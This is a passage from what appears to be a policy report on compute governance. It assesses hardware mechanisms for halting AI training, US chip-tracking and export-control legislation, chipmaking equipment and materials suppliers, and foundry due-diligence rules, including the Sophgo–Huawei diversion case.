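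Some of this could probably run on existing chips. The H100 verifies that Nvidia has signed its firmware, and it has counters that track the operations it performs, so Nvidia could try to write firmware that enforces a limit. Ansari considers this the cheapest and weakest route, since the counters are there for debugging and owners can access them. Owners can also simply decline the update. Licences that work even when the owner resists them still need research and development.

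### Limits on connections between chips

A connection limit would make it easier to halt training without cutting off services to users. A small group of chips can answer users' queries, but a frontier training run needs thousands that constantly exchange results. If each chip could communicate at full speed only with a small approved group, developers could still serve customers but would struggle to train large models.

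One proposal, which came out of a BIS request for comment, would limit traffic outside the approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte a second. The H100's links to neighbouring chips can carry 900 gigabytes a second. Shipped products include these fast links but not the restriction, and Ansari rates a version built into the chip as speculative. Limits in external network equipment are closer to ready, though the owner could replace that equipment.

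Developers are also learning to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, and it is unclear whether these methods will keep up with them. A limit strict enough to block such methods would also hinder scientific computing, and Ansari found no study determining where to set it. Since the chips would take years to arrive, the limit looks like the least promising of the features.

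### The Chip Security Act

Congress has focused mainly on location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

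The requirement has since become looser. The original definition of a "chip security mechanism", in the text published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, already allowed for software, firmware, hardware or physical security. A later redraft on the House Rules Committee's website gave on-site audits as an example. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In its May assessment of the bill, the Congressional Budget Office expected that BIS might choose among audits, legal attestations and location trackers, and estimated that companies' costs would be below the threshold at which federal law treats a private mandate as expensive (CBO, 2026). Huizenga's proposed amendment to the defence bill would begin with an official assessment of which mechanisms could work (*Amendment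 to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

The version cleared for the defence bill accepts inventory monitoring as an alternative to location tracking, according to Eastland. An exporter might be able to use that option with audits and good records, without changing the chip. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen reported for Reuters. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the committee's bill would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards.

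The defence bill still awaited its final votes in early December. In November the Trump administration had discussed the three chip measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

The Act would do little directly to bring about a halt. It is an anti-smuggling law for chips that go abroad, and most of the world's AI computing capacity stays in the United States. Reports of its contents mention no requirement to build in an off-switch. Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would come much closer to providing a way to halt use. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect.

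### Whether tracking is feasible

The chip industry has fought the bill partly on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in private. In a November interview with MIT Technology Review, he recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview and notes that nobody at Nvidia put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account.

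Foster sponsors the bill, so his memory of an unrecorded conversation is weak evidence on its own. Nvidia's conduct is stronger support. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company was requiring foreign neoclouds to install software that it says verifies the location of their chips. Together with the H100 demonstration, this makes "infeasible" hard to defend for recent Nvidia GPUs. "Untested" is fairer, at least at the scale of millions of chips and against owners who try to cheat. The association also represents companies whose chips may lack the features in Nvidia's, and most of the public evidence concerns Nvidia.

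### Objections to shut-off switches

Nvidia distinguishes sharply between monitoring chips and disabling them. Its August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, says the company's chips have no remote shut-off and argues that they never should. Its main argument is that a built-in switch is a security flaw that hackers and hostile states will look for and the owner can't remove. The post cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access was enough to put users off.

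The post contrasts such switches with optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "remote wipe" feature. Fleet Intelligence fitted that description when customers could refuse it, but it is no longer optional at foreign neoclouds. Nvidia has therefore given up its position on the owner's consent, but not on shut-off.

The security argument has little force against location checks, which give nobody control over the chip, but it is much stronger against licences. Someone who stole the signing key could license any chip, and someone who disrupted the issuer could stop chips that were entitled to run. Supporters of licences reply that the Clipper chip's design was secret, while a licence check could use open designs that anyone may inspect. But Intel's SGX, a feature meant to protect programs from the computer's owner, was public and widely studied, and researchers still broke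 it repeatedly. Supporters also suggest that several governments share the power to approve or refuse licences, so that no single theft or order is enough to license or stop a chip. Sharing control is sensible, but Ansari reports that no prototype exists.

Foreign buyers may also avoid chips that Washington could switch off. In 2025, Chinese officials accused Nvidia of hiding a remote shut-off in the H20, and the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents about it, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied the accusation while urging Congress not to require such a feature. The opposite argument, in the original Chip Security Act, is that the United States can safely allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries if sellers can show where their chips are. That seems right for location checks, but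 buyers of chips with an off-switch would have to trust the United States to use it with restraint for as long as they owned the chips. Most buyers have few other suppliers at present, but a government that fears a shut-off has good reason to fund alternatives.

The owner can also tamper with the chip, because it has the chip and can open it. Ansari sorts attackers by their resources. Companies that want to save money will mostly look for weaknesses in software, and current techniques can deal with many of those. Well-funded groups could attack some chips physically. A state with specialist laboratories could probably defeat the protection on any single chip, but repeating the work on thousands would cost too much. Ansari worries more about a state corrupting the design or manufacture of a whole batch.

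Because perfect protection isn't achievable, Ansari recommends chips that show evidence of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals and records. This approach suits a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but it is less useful for chips smuggled into a country that refuses inspections.

### How long until the chips are in place

The hardest objection to answer concerns older chips. Ansari reports an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the full mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began in earnest in January 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035.

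Rapid growth partly solves the problem of older chips that lack the feature. If capacity keeps doubling every nine months, chips made before the feature's launch would make up only about 2.5% of total capacity four years later. But at the same pace, chips without the feature would already amount to 4 to 40 times today's capacity by the time it was developed. A developer that gathered a fraction of those chips could still train very large models. And if a government halted production in the meantime, new chips would never replace the old ones.

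No feature in shipped chips could halt their use today. A halt order would have to go to data-centre owners, and the existing features could at best help show whether they had obeyed. Location checks could confirm that a known chip was still where its owner said it was, and Fleet Intelligence's power and utilisation readings could show whether an enrolled GPU was busy. Software could bring both to many recent Nvidia chips, probably within months if Nvidia and its customers cooperated. Licences and off-switches that work against an owner's will are at least five years from wide use by the estimate Ansari reports, even if Nvidia dropped its opposition now.

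## Suppliers of chipmaking machines and materials

A leading-edge foundry gets most of its machines from five companies: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States. If they stopped selling it machines, the foundry couldn't expand, but it could keep making AI chips on the ones it has. If they also withdrew their engineers, spare parts and software, those machines would start to fail, though experts disagree about how soon.

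### How an EUV machine prints a chip

A foundry prints circuits in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer. Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer lines, according to a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest line ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good production. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion, which raises the aperture to 1.35. They can print lines about 43 nanometres wide in one exposure. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so a machine with an aperture of 0.33 can print lines about 12 nanometres wide.

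According to Blaze Media's *It's not the next Jason Bourne flick*, an EUV machine fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum and hits each with a laser, which turns the tin into a plasma that emits EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine must keep it in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors. The light reflects off the photomask, and more mirrors shrink its pattern and focus it on the wafer.

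Foundries still print the coarser layers with DUV. A foundry without EUV can build up a fine pattern from several DUV exposures, as Chinese foundries do. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that this costs more and causes more errors.

### Why ASML has no rival

Research on EUV began in the 1980s, and the first commercial electronics made with it appeared in 2019. Few companies could wait that long for a return. ASML shared the cost with its main customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which in 2012 put €1.38 billion into development and took stakes in the company. In 2001 ASML had also bought Silicon Valley Group, which brought it closer to the American researchers who had done the early work. Nikon and Canon of Japan, strong competitors in earlier kinds of lithography, had no comparable network of suppliers and customers and fell behind.

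ASML relies on a few suppliers that would be about as hard to replace as ASML itself. Zeiss of Germany makes the mirrors, which are coated with more than 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Trumpf, also German, makes the laser that strikes the tin. Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013, develops the light source. Germany could therefore halt production of new EUV machines by stopping supplies from Zeiss or Trumpf, and the United States could do so by stopping supplies from Cymer.

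### The other machine makers

Besides printing and etching patterns, a foundry deposits thin layers of material, implants substances that change the silicon's electrical properties, polishes the surface and checks for defects. The shares in this table are rough, commonly cited industry estimates.

| Company | Country | Main machines | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography | Only maker of EUV machines and the largest maker of DUV |
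| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition, implanting, polishing | A leader in several steps, with rivals in each |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition | A leader in etching, alongside Tokyo Electron |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement | More than half of its market |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating wafers with photoresist and developing it, etching, deposition | About 90% of coating and developing machines |

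A foundry that lost Applied Materials as a supplier could buy some replacements from Lam or Tokyo Electron. But it tunes each step of a process to a particular machine, so it would need months of testing before using a replacement in production. If it lost KLA, it would lack the good inspection it needs to find what is spoiling its chips. A US government order barring the three Californian firms from supplying a foundry could therefore do serious damage even if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept supplying it.

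### Photoresist, wafers and insulating film

Japan has an even stronger position in materials. By the usual estimates, its companies make about nine-tenths of the most advanced photoresist. The main producers are Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical, Fujifilm and JSR, which a state-backed Japanese fund bought in 2024. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, another Japanese firm, make roughly half of the world's silicon wafers, and companies in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea make most of the rest. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all of the insulating film that separates the layers of wiring in the base under a packaged processor.

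Factories use these materials up, so an embargo would affect production much sooner than a refusal to sell machines. Photoresist keeps for only months, which limits how much a foundry can stockpile. A complete Japanese embargo would probably stop leading-edge production within months. The exact time would depend on the size of companies' stocks, which they don't publish.

Japan has used this power in a milder form. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it began to require individual licences for exports of three chip materials to South Korea, including EUV photoresist. Korean factories kept running, partly because Japan started granting licences within weeks and partly because Samsung reportedly found photoresist in Belgium. But the rule still pushed South Korea to develop its own suppliers.

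An order to the materials makers would also be indiscriminate. A photoresist company knows which factory it supplies, but the factory may use the same bottle for a phone processor and an AI chip.

### Refusing to sell new machines

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" on AI training, with measures that include export controls on chipmaking tools and limits on chip production. ASML would be an easy company to regulate for this purpose. It sells each EUV machine for more than €200 million and says it knows the location of all 340 it has made.

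Halting ASML's shipments of EUV machines would take effect slowly. ASML had shipped more than 200 of them by May 2024, so the total it had made grew by less than 70% over the next two years. At Epoch AI's trend of 2.5-fold growth a year, sales of AI computing capacity would have grown about sixfold in that time. Most of that growth must have come from better chips and from factory capacity that went to AI instead of other products. If ASML shipped nothing more, TSMC could still increase its output of AI chips for a while by making fewer phone processors. Foundries also plan factories years ahead, and the machines for the next ones may already have arrived.

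Seven years of refusing to sell China EUV machines have limited its production of AI chips but not stopped it. The Netherlands, under heavy American pressure, blocked the first sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer in 2019, and ASML says none has ever gone there. Chinese foundries turned to DUV machines and bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The foundries have used DUV machines to make Huawei's AI chips, but the lack of EUV is widely seen as one of the main limits on how many Huawei can produce.

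### Withdrawing engineers, parts and software

Lithography and etching machines need constant maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* EUV machines are especially hard to maintain because the tin that produces their light gradually dirties the nearest mirror.

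Estimates vary on how long the machines would last without this help. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the foreign machines in China's most advanced factories to stop working within a year. *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a Bloomberg report syndicated in the Bangkok Post, cites unnamed people who said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. PC Gamer's *The US seeks not just to block China's access* quotes Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who expected a more drawn-out decline, with a manufacturer fighting "a sort of rearguard action" to keep its machines running. None of these estimates is supported by a published failure rate or a test.

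Since October 2022, US rules have barred Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories, and those factories are still producing. This counts against predictions that production would collapse suddenly without servicing. But it is at most a partial test, because ASML and Tokyo Electron have continued servicing their machines there, and China is better at making replacements for American etching and deposition machines than for Dutch lithography machines.

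ChinaTalk gives further reasons to expect a slow decline in China. Most engineers who service the machines are local, and Chinese factories could hire them. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser source, usually from Cymer or Gigaphoton of Japan, but a Beijing company makes an alternative, and unauthorised dealers sell many kinds of parts. The critics IO+ cites add that Chinese engineers could take the scanners apart to modify and copy them.

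If ASML stopped supplying parts and service to TSMC, TSMC could still do some routine maintenance on its EUV machines, but it could not buy the mirrors or the tin-striking lasers from anyone else. Its output would probably begin to fall within months, and sooner if it held few spare parts. Ordering TSMC to stop would work faster, so withdrawing service makes most sense against a foundry that refuses to stop.

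### Can ASML switch EUV machines off remotely?

The often-repeated claim that ASML and TSMC can disable EUV machines remotely goes back to Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (21 May 2024), which relies on unnamed sources. In the longer version in the Bangkok Post, two of these sources said ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could disable TSMC's machines remotely. They linked this ability to ASML's servicing and updates. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

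Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in September 2023 that an invasion of Taiwan would leave the company's factories "non-operable". He didn't mention an off switch, and his remark would also be true if the factories only lost foreign parts and engineers.

More evidence appeared in 2026, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML he was concerned that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML replied with a document listing 314 machines in use and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. Jacobs, in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, reports that the document also says ASML can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV machines. (American officials remain sceptical and say that ASML shipped related equipment to China. ASML denies having sent anything specific to EUV,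 and the officials have published no evidence.)

ASML says publicly that it monitors its EUV machines online, but the claim that it can shut them down comes only from anonymous sources. Nobody has publicly explained how a shutdown would work, whether TSMC would have to cooperate, or whether the machines could be restarted. An occupier may or may not be able to prevent a shutdown by disconnecting the machines first, though ASML would notice the disconnection.

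If TSMC accepted a halt, it could turn off its own machines, so a remote shut-off would add little. ASML's monitoring might be more useful, because it could help inspectors confirm that the machines had stayed off. The monitoring could not help them enforce a halt on AI chips alone, since the same machines also print processors for phones.

### Dutch, Japanese and American licences

The Netherlands prohibits sales of EUV machines to China. Since 2023 ASML has also needed a Dutch licence to ship its more advanced immersion DUV machines outside the European Union, and in 2024 the government extended the requirement to two older models. The requirement also covers Taiwan, so the Netherlands could in principle use it to hold up shipments there. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls in July 2023, with easier terms for 42 trusted destinations, including Taiwan.

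Both governments still let their companies service machines in advanced Chinese factories, even kinds they would no longer allow to be sold there. American companies are not allowed to do this, and their complaint about it is one reason for the MATCH Act.

The United States could use the foreign direct product rule to restrict exports of Dutch and Japanese machines that rely on American technology. So far it has mostly exempted allied suppliers and negotiated with their governments instead.

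### What the MATCH Act would change

The MATCH Act would put a time limit on those negotiations. The Senate version gives allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, with up to 90 more possible, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), offered in committee in April, allows 240 days and up to 60 more. If an ally hadn't adopted the controls by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's companies.

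The House text has two main parts. The first covers whole countries: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any others that the secretary of state adds from an existing US list. Exporters would need a licence to send them critical machines, including immersion DUV scanners, and officials would normally refuse it. The second covers particular factories, including any advanced-chip factory in those countries. It would require a licence for servicing there, including remote software updates and staff training. Existing plants in China that foreign companies own and run would be exempt, and the Act would expire after five years.

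Servicing was the most contested part. The Senate version would have required officials to refuse the licences as a matter of policy. Eastland reports that the version cleared for the defence bill would require companies to get American permission to service restricted machines, but would not ban servicing outright. The effect would depend on how freely BIS granted permission. It was still unclear in early December which deadline had survived.

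If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the Senate's 150 days would end on 30 May 2027 and the House's 240 days on 28 August. Chinese factories could use that time to stock up on machines and parts, a risk acknowledged in the House text. The bill would not affect TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which make the chips that American developers train on.

### The argument over allied controls

Supporters of the bill argue that one country's controls fail if customers can buy from another country. China's purchases of DUV machines are good evidence for this. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group quoted by IO+, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". Supporters also say the present rules leave a gap because they focus on individual factories. A Chinese company can buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one, according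 to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

They also appeal to fairness, because American companies gave up servicing work that their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept. ChinaTalk says such work can bring in up to 25% of a company's income. That seems far too high for ASML, whose service revenue in China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, according to IO+, or about 3% to 4% of its total revenue in 2025.

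ASML has much more to lose from a ban on sales. China accounted for 29.1% of its revenue in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, and the company expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026. Some of these sales would probably survive a ban, because ASML also sells simpler machines to factories that make older chips. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. He has an interest in saying so, but China is already trying to build its own EUV machine, and customers that can no longer get foreign machines or repairs have a strong reason to pay for local ones.

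The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States applying its law to Dutch companies. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told The Economist that each country should judge for itself what technology its companies develop and what risks that carries. The Dutch also see a contradiction in the United States restricting older DUV machines while allowing Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip that can only be made with EUV machines. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his government was trying to stop the bill from passing.

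China also introduced rules in 2026 that allow it to punish foreign companies for obeying American export controls, so ASML could break one country's law by following the other's. After the Netherlands took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, in September 2025, China retaliated by blocking the firm's exports from its Chinese plants, and European and Japanese carmakers ran short of parts.

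## Foundries that make the processor dies

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication, and Samsung and Intel do most of the rest. Unlike the machine makers, a foundry knows whose chip is on each wafer, so it can stop making one design and continue making the others. US law relies on this knowledge and requires foundries to check who their customers are. The strictest checks date from 2025, after TSMC unwittingly made at least about two million processor dies that ended up with Huawei, which US rules barred it from supplying.

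### From a design file to a finished wafer

The designer's layout file describes every shape on every layer of the chip. The foundry's software alters these shapes to compensate for the way light blurs fine patterns. Without this correction, a rectangle would print with rounded ends. A mask shop then draws each layer on a photomask with an electron beam. A leading-edge chip needs dozens of masks, and a set can cost more than $10 million.

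Wafers travel through the factory in sealed boxes of 25. The early steps build the transistors, and the later ones add a dozen or more layers of metal wiring above them. The factory's computers log each box at each machine. Some steps must follow the previous one within hours, before air damages an exposed surface, so an abrupt shutdown would ruin many of the wafers in progress.

At the end, machines touch each die with fine probes and record which ones work. A lithography machine can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, or 858 square millimetres, and AI designers use nearly all of it. The H100's die measures 814. The usual estimate for the number of dies on a wafer of diameter d is:

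dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

A is the area of one die, and the second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 63 H100 dies. If a process leaves an average of D defects per square centimetre, scattered at random, the share of dies with none is e^(−A×D), with A in square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a plausible figure for a mature process, 44% of H100 dies would be flawless, or about 28 per wafer. The same wafer would hold about 640 phone processors of 100 square millimetres, 90% of them flawless. Nvidia sells H100s with some of their arithmetic units switched off, so it can use many of the flawed dies too. Anyone who knows how many H100 wafers a factory started can therefore calculate the maximum number of H100s it could have produced from them.

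### Where the advanced foundries are

Names such as "3-nanometre" refer to generations of a manufacturing process and no longer measure any part of the chip. This table lists the main sites outside China that make or are preparing to make chips at 7 nanometres or finer.

| Company | Site | Main advanced processes |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Tainan, Taiwan | 5- and 3-nanometre, including most AI dies |
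| TSMC | Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2-nanometre |
| TSMC | Taichung, Taiwan | 7-nanometre |
| TSMC | Phoenix, Arizona | 4-nanometre, including some Blackwell dies |
| Samsung | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea | 7- to 2-nanometre |
| Samsung | Taylor, Texas | 2-nanometre, in a new plant |
| Intel | Oregon and Arizona | 18A, roughly comparable to 2-nanometre |
| Intel | Leixlip, Ireland | Intel 4 and Intel 3 |
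| Intel | Kiryat Gat, Israel | Intel 7, roughly comparable to 7-nanometre |
| Rapidus | Chitose, Japan | 2-nanometre prototypes |

TSMC's Tainan factories matter most for AI because they run the improved 5-nanometre process used for Nvidia's Blackwell dies and the 3-nanometre process used for Rubin's. The United States has a TSMC plant in Arizona, but the first Blackwell wafers made there still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's factories in Nanjing and Kumamoto make less advanced chips. In China, SMIC makes Huawei's AI dies.

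A long halt that left out Samsung and Intel would mostly transfer the business to them, despite their small share. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025. The 10% made outside TSMC would nearly have covered that. If TSMC alone stopped, the designers could try to move their chips, but they would have to redo the layouts, and Samsung has struggled to get enough working chips from its newest processes. A move would probably take two years or more, though Tesla has already chosen Samsung's Texas plant for a future AI chip.

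Chip designers commit to a process early. TSMC released a nearly final design kit for A14, its next major process, in November 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*). It plans to start production in 2028. A regulator with access to the list of companies using the kit would have more than a year's notice of the next generation of AI chips.

### What a foundry knows about a chip

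A foundry can work out a die's area and approximate transistor count from the layout file, and it knows how many wafers the customer wants and which packaging plant receives them. An engineer who studied the layout could probably recognise an AI chip from its large repeated blocks of arithmetic circuits, but customers expect their foundry to examine their designs as little as possible because it also works for their competitors.

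The foundry doesn't know who will buy the finished chip or what they will run on it. It also knows less than the designer about the chip's speed, which depends on the clock rate and the number formats the chip supports. The foundry relies on its own customer's paperwork to know who that customer is, so it can be misled if the paperwork is wrong.

### How Sophgo's order reached Huawei

US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in September 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, later ordered dies made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI training chip. TSMC reported the finding to the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, whose order matched the die. Sophgo said it had never had a business relationship with Huawei.

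TSMC has not published the number of dies. In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, citing government officials, put it at more than 2 million. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, estimated nearly 3 million. A 910B die measures about 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer. Even 2 million dies would have taken about 25,000 wafers, a very large order for a little-known company. Bitmain was already a substantial TSMC customer, which may have made the order look less unusual. It is not publicly known whether anyone at TSMC questioned it.

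Huawei kept the dies despite the American response. In November 2024 BIS told TSMC by letter to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips at 7 nanometres or finer, and in January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List. TSMC also reportedly dropped PowerAIR, a Singapore company, over concerns about a similar link to Huawei. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more.

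TSMC had the customer's name, the layout and the wafer count, but the discovery came from an outside laboratory, after Huawei had put the chips into products. Checks that depend on a foundry noticing something suspicious worked poorly in this case.

### The presumption that a die is for a data centre

BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry to presume that a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer is a controlled data-centre chip unless specific evidence shows otherwise. The controlled category, 3A090.a, covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. For the H100, it is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.

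WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes three ways to overcome the presumption. An approved or authorised designer can attest that the chip is below the performance limits. Otherwise, the foundry can package the chip itself outside China and the other restricted countries and confirm its transistor count, or an approved packaging contractor can do so. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. Chips without HBM have somewhat higher limits from 2027.

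The foundry estimates a package's transistor count by multiplying each die's area by the highest transistor density its process can achieve, then adding up the dies. A 5-nanometre process fits about 138 million transistors in a square millimetre, so a die reaches the 30 billion limit at about 217 square millimetres. A 16-nanometre process fits about 29 million. At that density, even the largest die a machine can print would have about 25 billion transistors, so only a package with more than one die could exceed the limit.

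Approved designers are companies that BIS has listed after a review. An interagency committee considers their compliance with export controls, their ability to prevent misuse of computing resources, and their relationships with American and foreign companies, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek.

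Authorised status is a temporary alternative for companies based in Taiwan or a country in one of two groups of US allies and partners. The designer must have no parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, and must agree to give the foundry information about its business, which the foundry passes to BIS. ArentFox Schiff, another law firm, says these reports are quarterly. From 31 December 2026, a designer can keep authorised status only if it has applied for approval, and then only for 180 days, according to the Federal Register. A European start-up that applies on the last day will lose the status at the end of June 2027 unless BIS has approved it by then.

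### What the November 2026 rule changed

The November rule closed both transistor-count routes to any designer located in, or with an ultimate parent based in, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or three US country groups that include China and Russia. These designers now generally need approved or authorised status, according to the National Law Review. Foundries have to check both where a designer is located and where its ultimate parent is based, so a design office in Germany with a Singaporean parent can lose the old routes.

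The rule also added a licence requirement for AI dies that applies whatever their destination, if the designer is neither approved nor authorised.

| Designer's status | How the foundry can clear an ordinary advanced chip | Extra licence for an AI die |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | The designer attests to its performance | No |
| Authorised | The designer attests, and the foundry reports to BIS | No |
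| Neither, outside the listed countries | The foundry or an approved packager confirms the transistor count | Yes, for any destination |
| Neither, in a listed country | It generally can't, unless the designer gains a status | Yes, for any destination |

This can affect friendly countries such as Israel. Israel is outside the groups that can qualify as authorised, so an Israeli designer of advanced AI chips needs approved status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for any designer without it. Amazon's Annapurna Labs, which began in Israel and still designs chips there, should avoid this because it belongs to an approved American company, but an independent Israeli start-up has to apply for approval and wait.

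TSMC acted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the company would halt some orders at 16 nanometres and finer unless customers obtained US licences. Chinese designers would mostly have to use its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes and could not use HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it knew of the rule and would comply where it applied.

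Samsung's foundry may also lose business. The closed routes had let it and Korean packaging companies quickly handle orders from designers in third countries, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*, a report for South Korea's Electronic Times (이, 2026).

The new rule mainly reduces the number of designers who can use a low transistor count to clear their chips. The presumption had applied at 16 or 14 nanometres since January 2025, and the regulatory text quoted in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) still includes transistor-count criteria. Some reports overstated the change. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, which draws on Nikkei Asia, says earlier controls only concerned high-performance AI chips and that the new rule extends them to all chips at those sizes.

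### Would the rules catch another Sophgo?

As written, the 2025 rule would have required TSMC to get a licence to fill Sophgo's order, whether or not TSMC suspected Huawei was involved. Sophgo was Chinese and not approved, and BIS's method would have put its die at about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit.

A buyer could still use a company in Taiwan or Europe whose owners conceal their links to China. This is harder than it was in 2023, because an authorised designer has to provide information that goes to BIS and then apply for approval. BIS also requires foundries to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership. But a foundry can't easily detect a false shareholder register, and approved designers largely vouch for their own chips, so the check on those designers depends on BIS having chosen them well.

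Washington could also use designer status to halt production, though it has not done so. BIS can suspend or revoke an approved designer's listing. If it did this to Nvidia, and Nvidia did not qualify as an authorised designer, TSMC would need a US licence to send Nvidia's AI dies to another company in Taiwan or to export them to another foreign country. Nvidia would surely sue if the reason was unrelated to diversion. The licence requirement would also not cover chips that TSMC packaged itself and shipped directly to the United States, since export law does not generally cover imports. Suspending a designer's status may still be the quickest way under present law to stop most production for one company.

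### Stopping AI dies without stopping phone chips

Epoch AI estimates that the world's foundries made roughly 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for the chips shipped in 2025, and that the four big American AI designers used 12% of them, or about 400,000. It derives the total from TSMC's revenue and estimated wafer prices. Its estimates for Google and Amazon are probably a little low because they leave out chips still in production. Their share has probably risen since, as AI chip sales have grown much faster than foundry capacity. An order to close the advanced factories would still disrupt the supply of far more phones, computers and cars than AI systems.

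TSMC knows which masks belong to each Nvidia design, so it could easily identify the AI chips and stop using their masks immediately. It could use the freed capacity to make phone and computer chips, which would reduce its losses and win the halt some support among its other customers.

A law needs a definition that outsiders can check, and simple measures don't work well:

- Transistor count fails because Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100's 80 billion.
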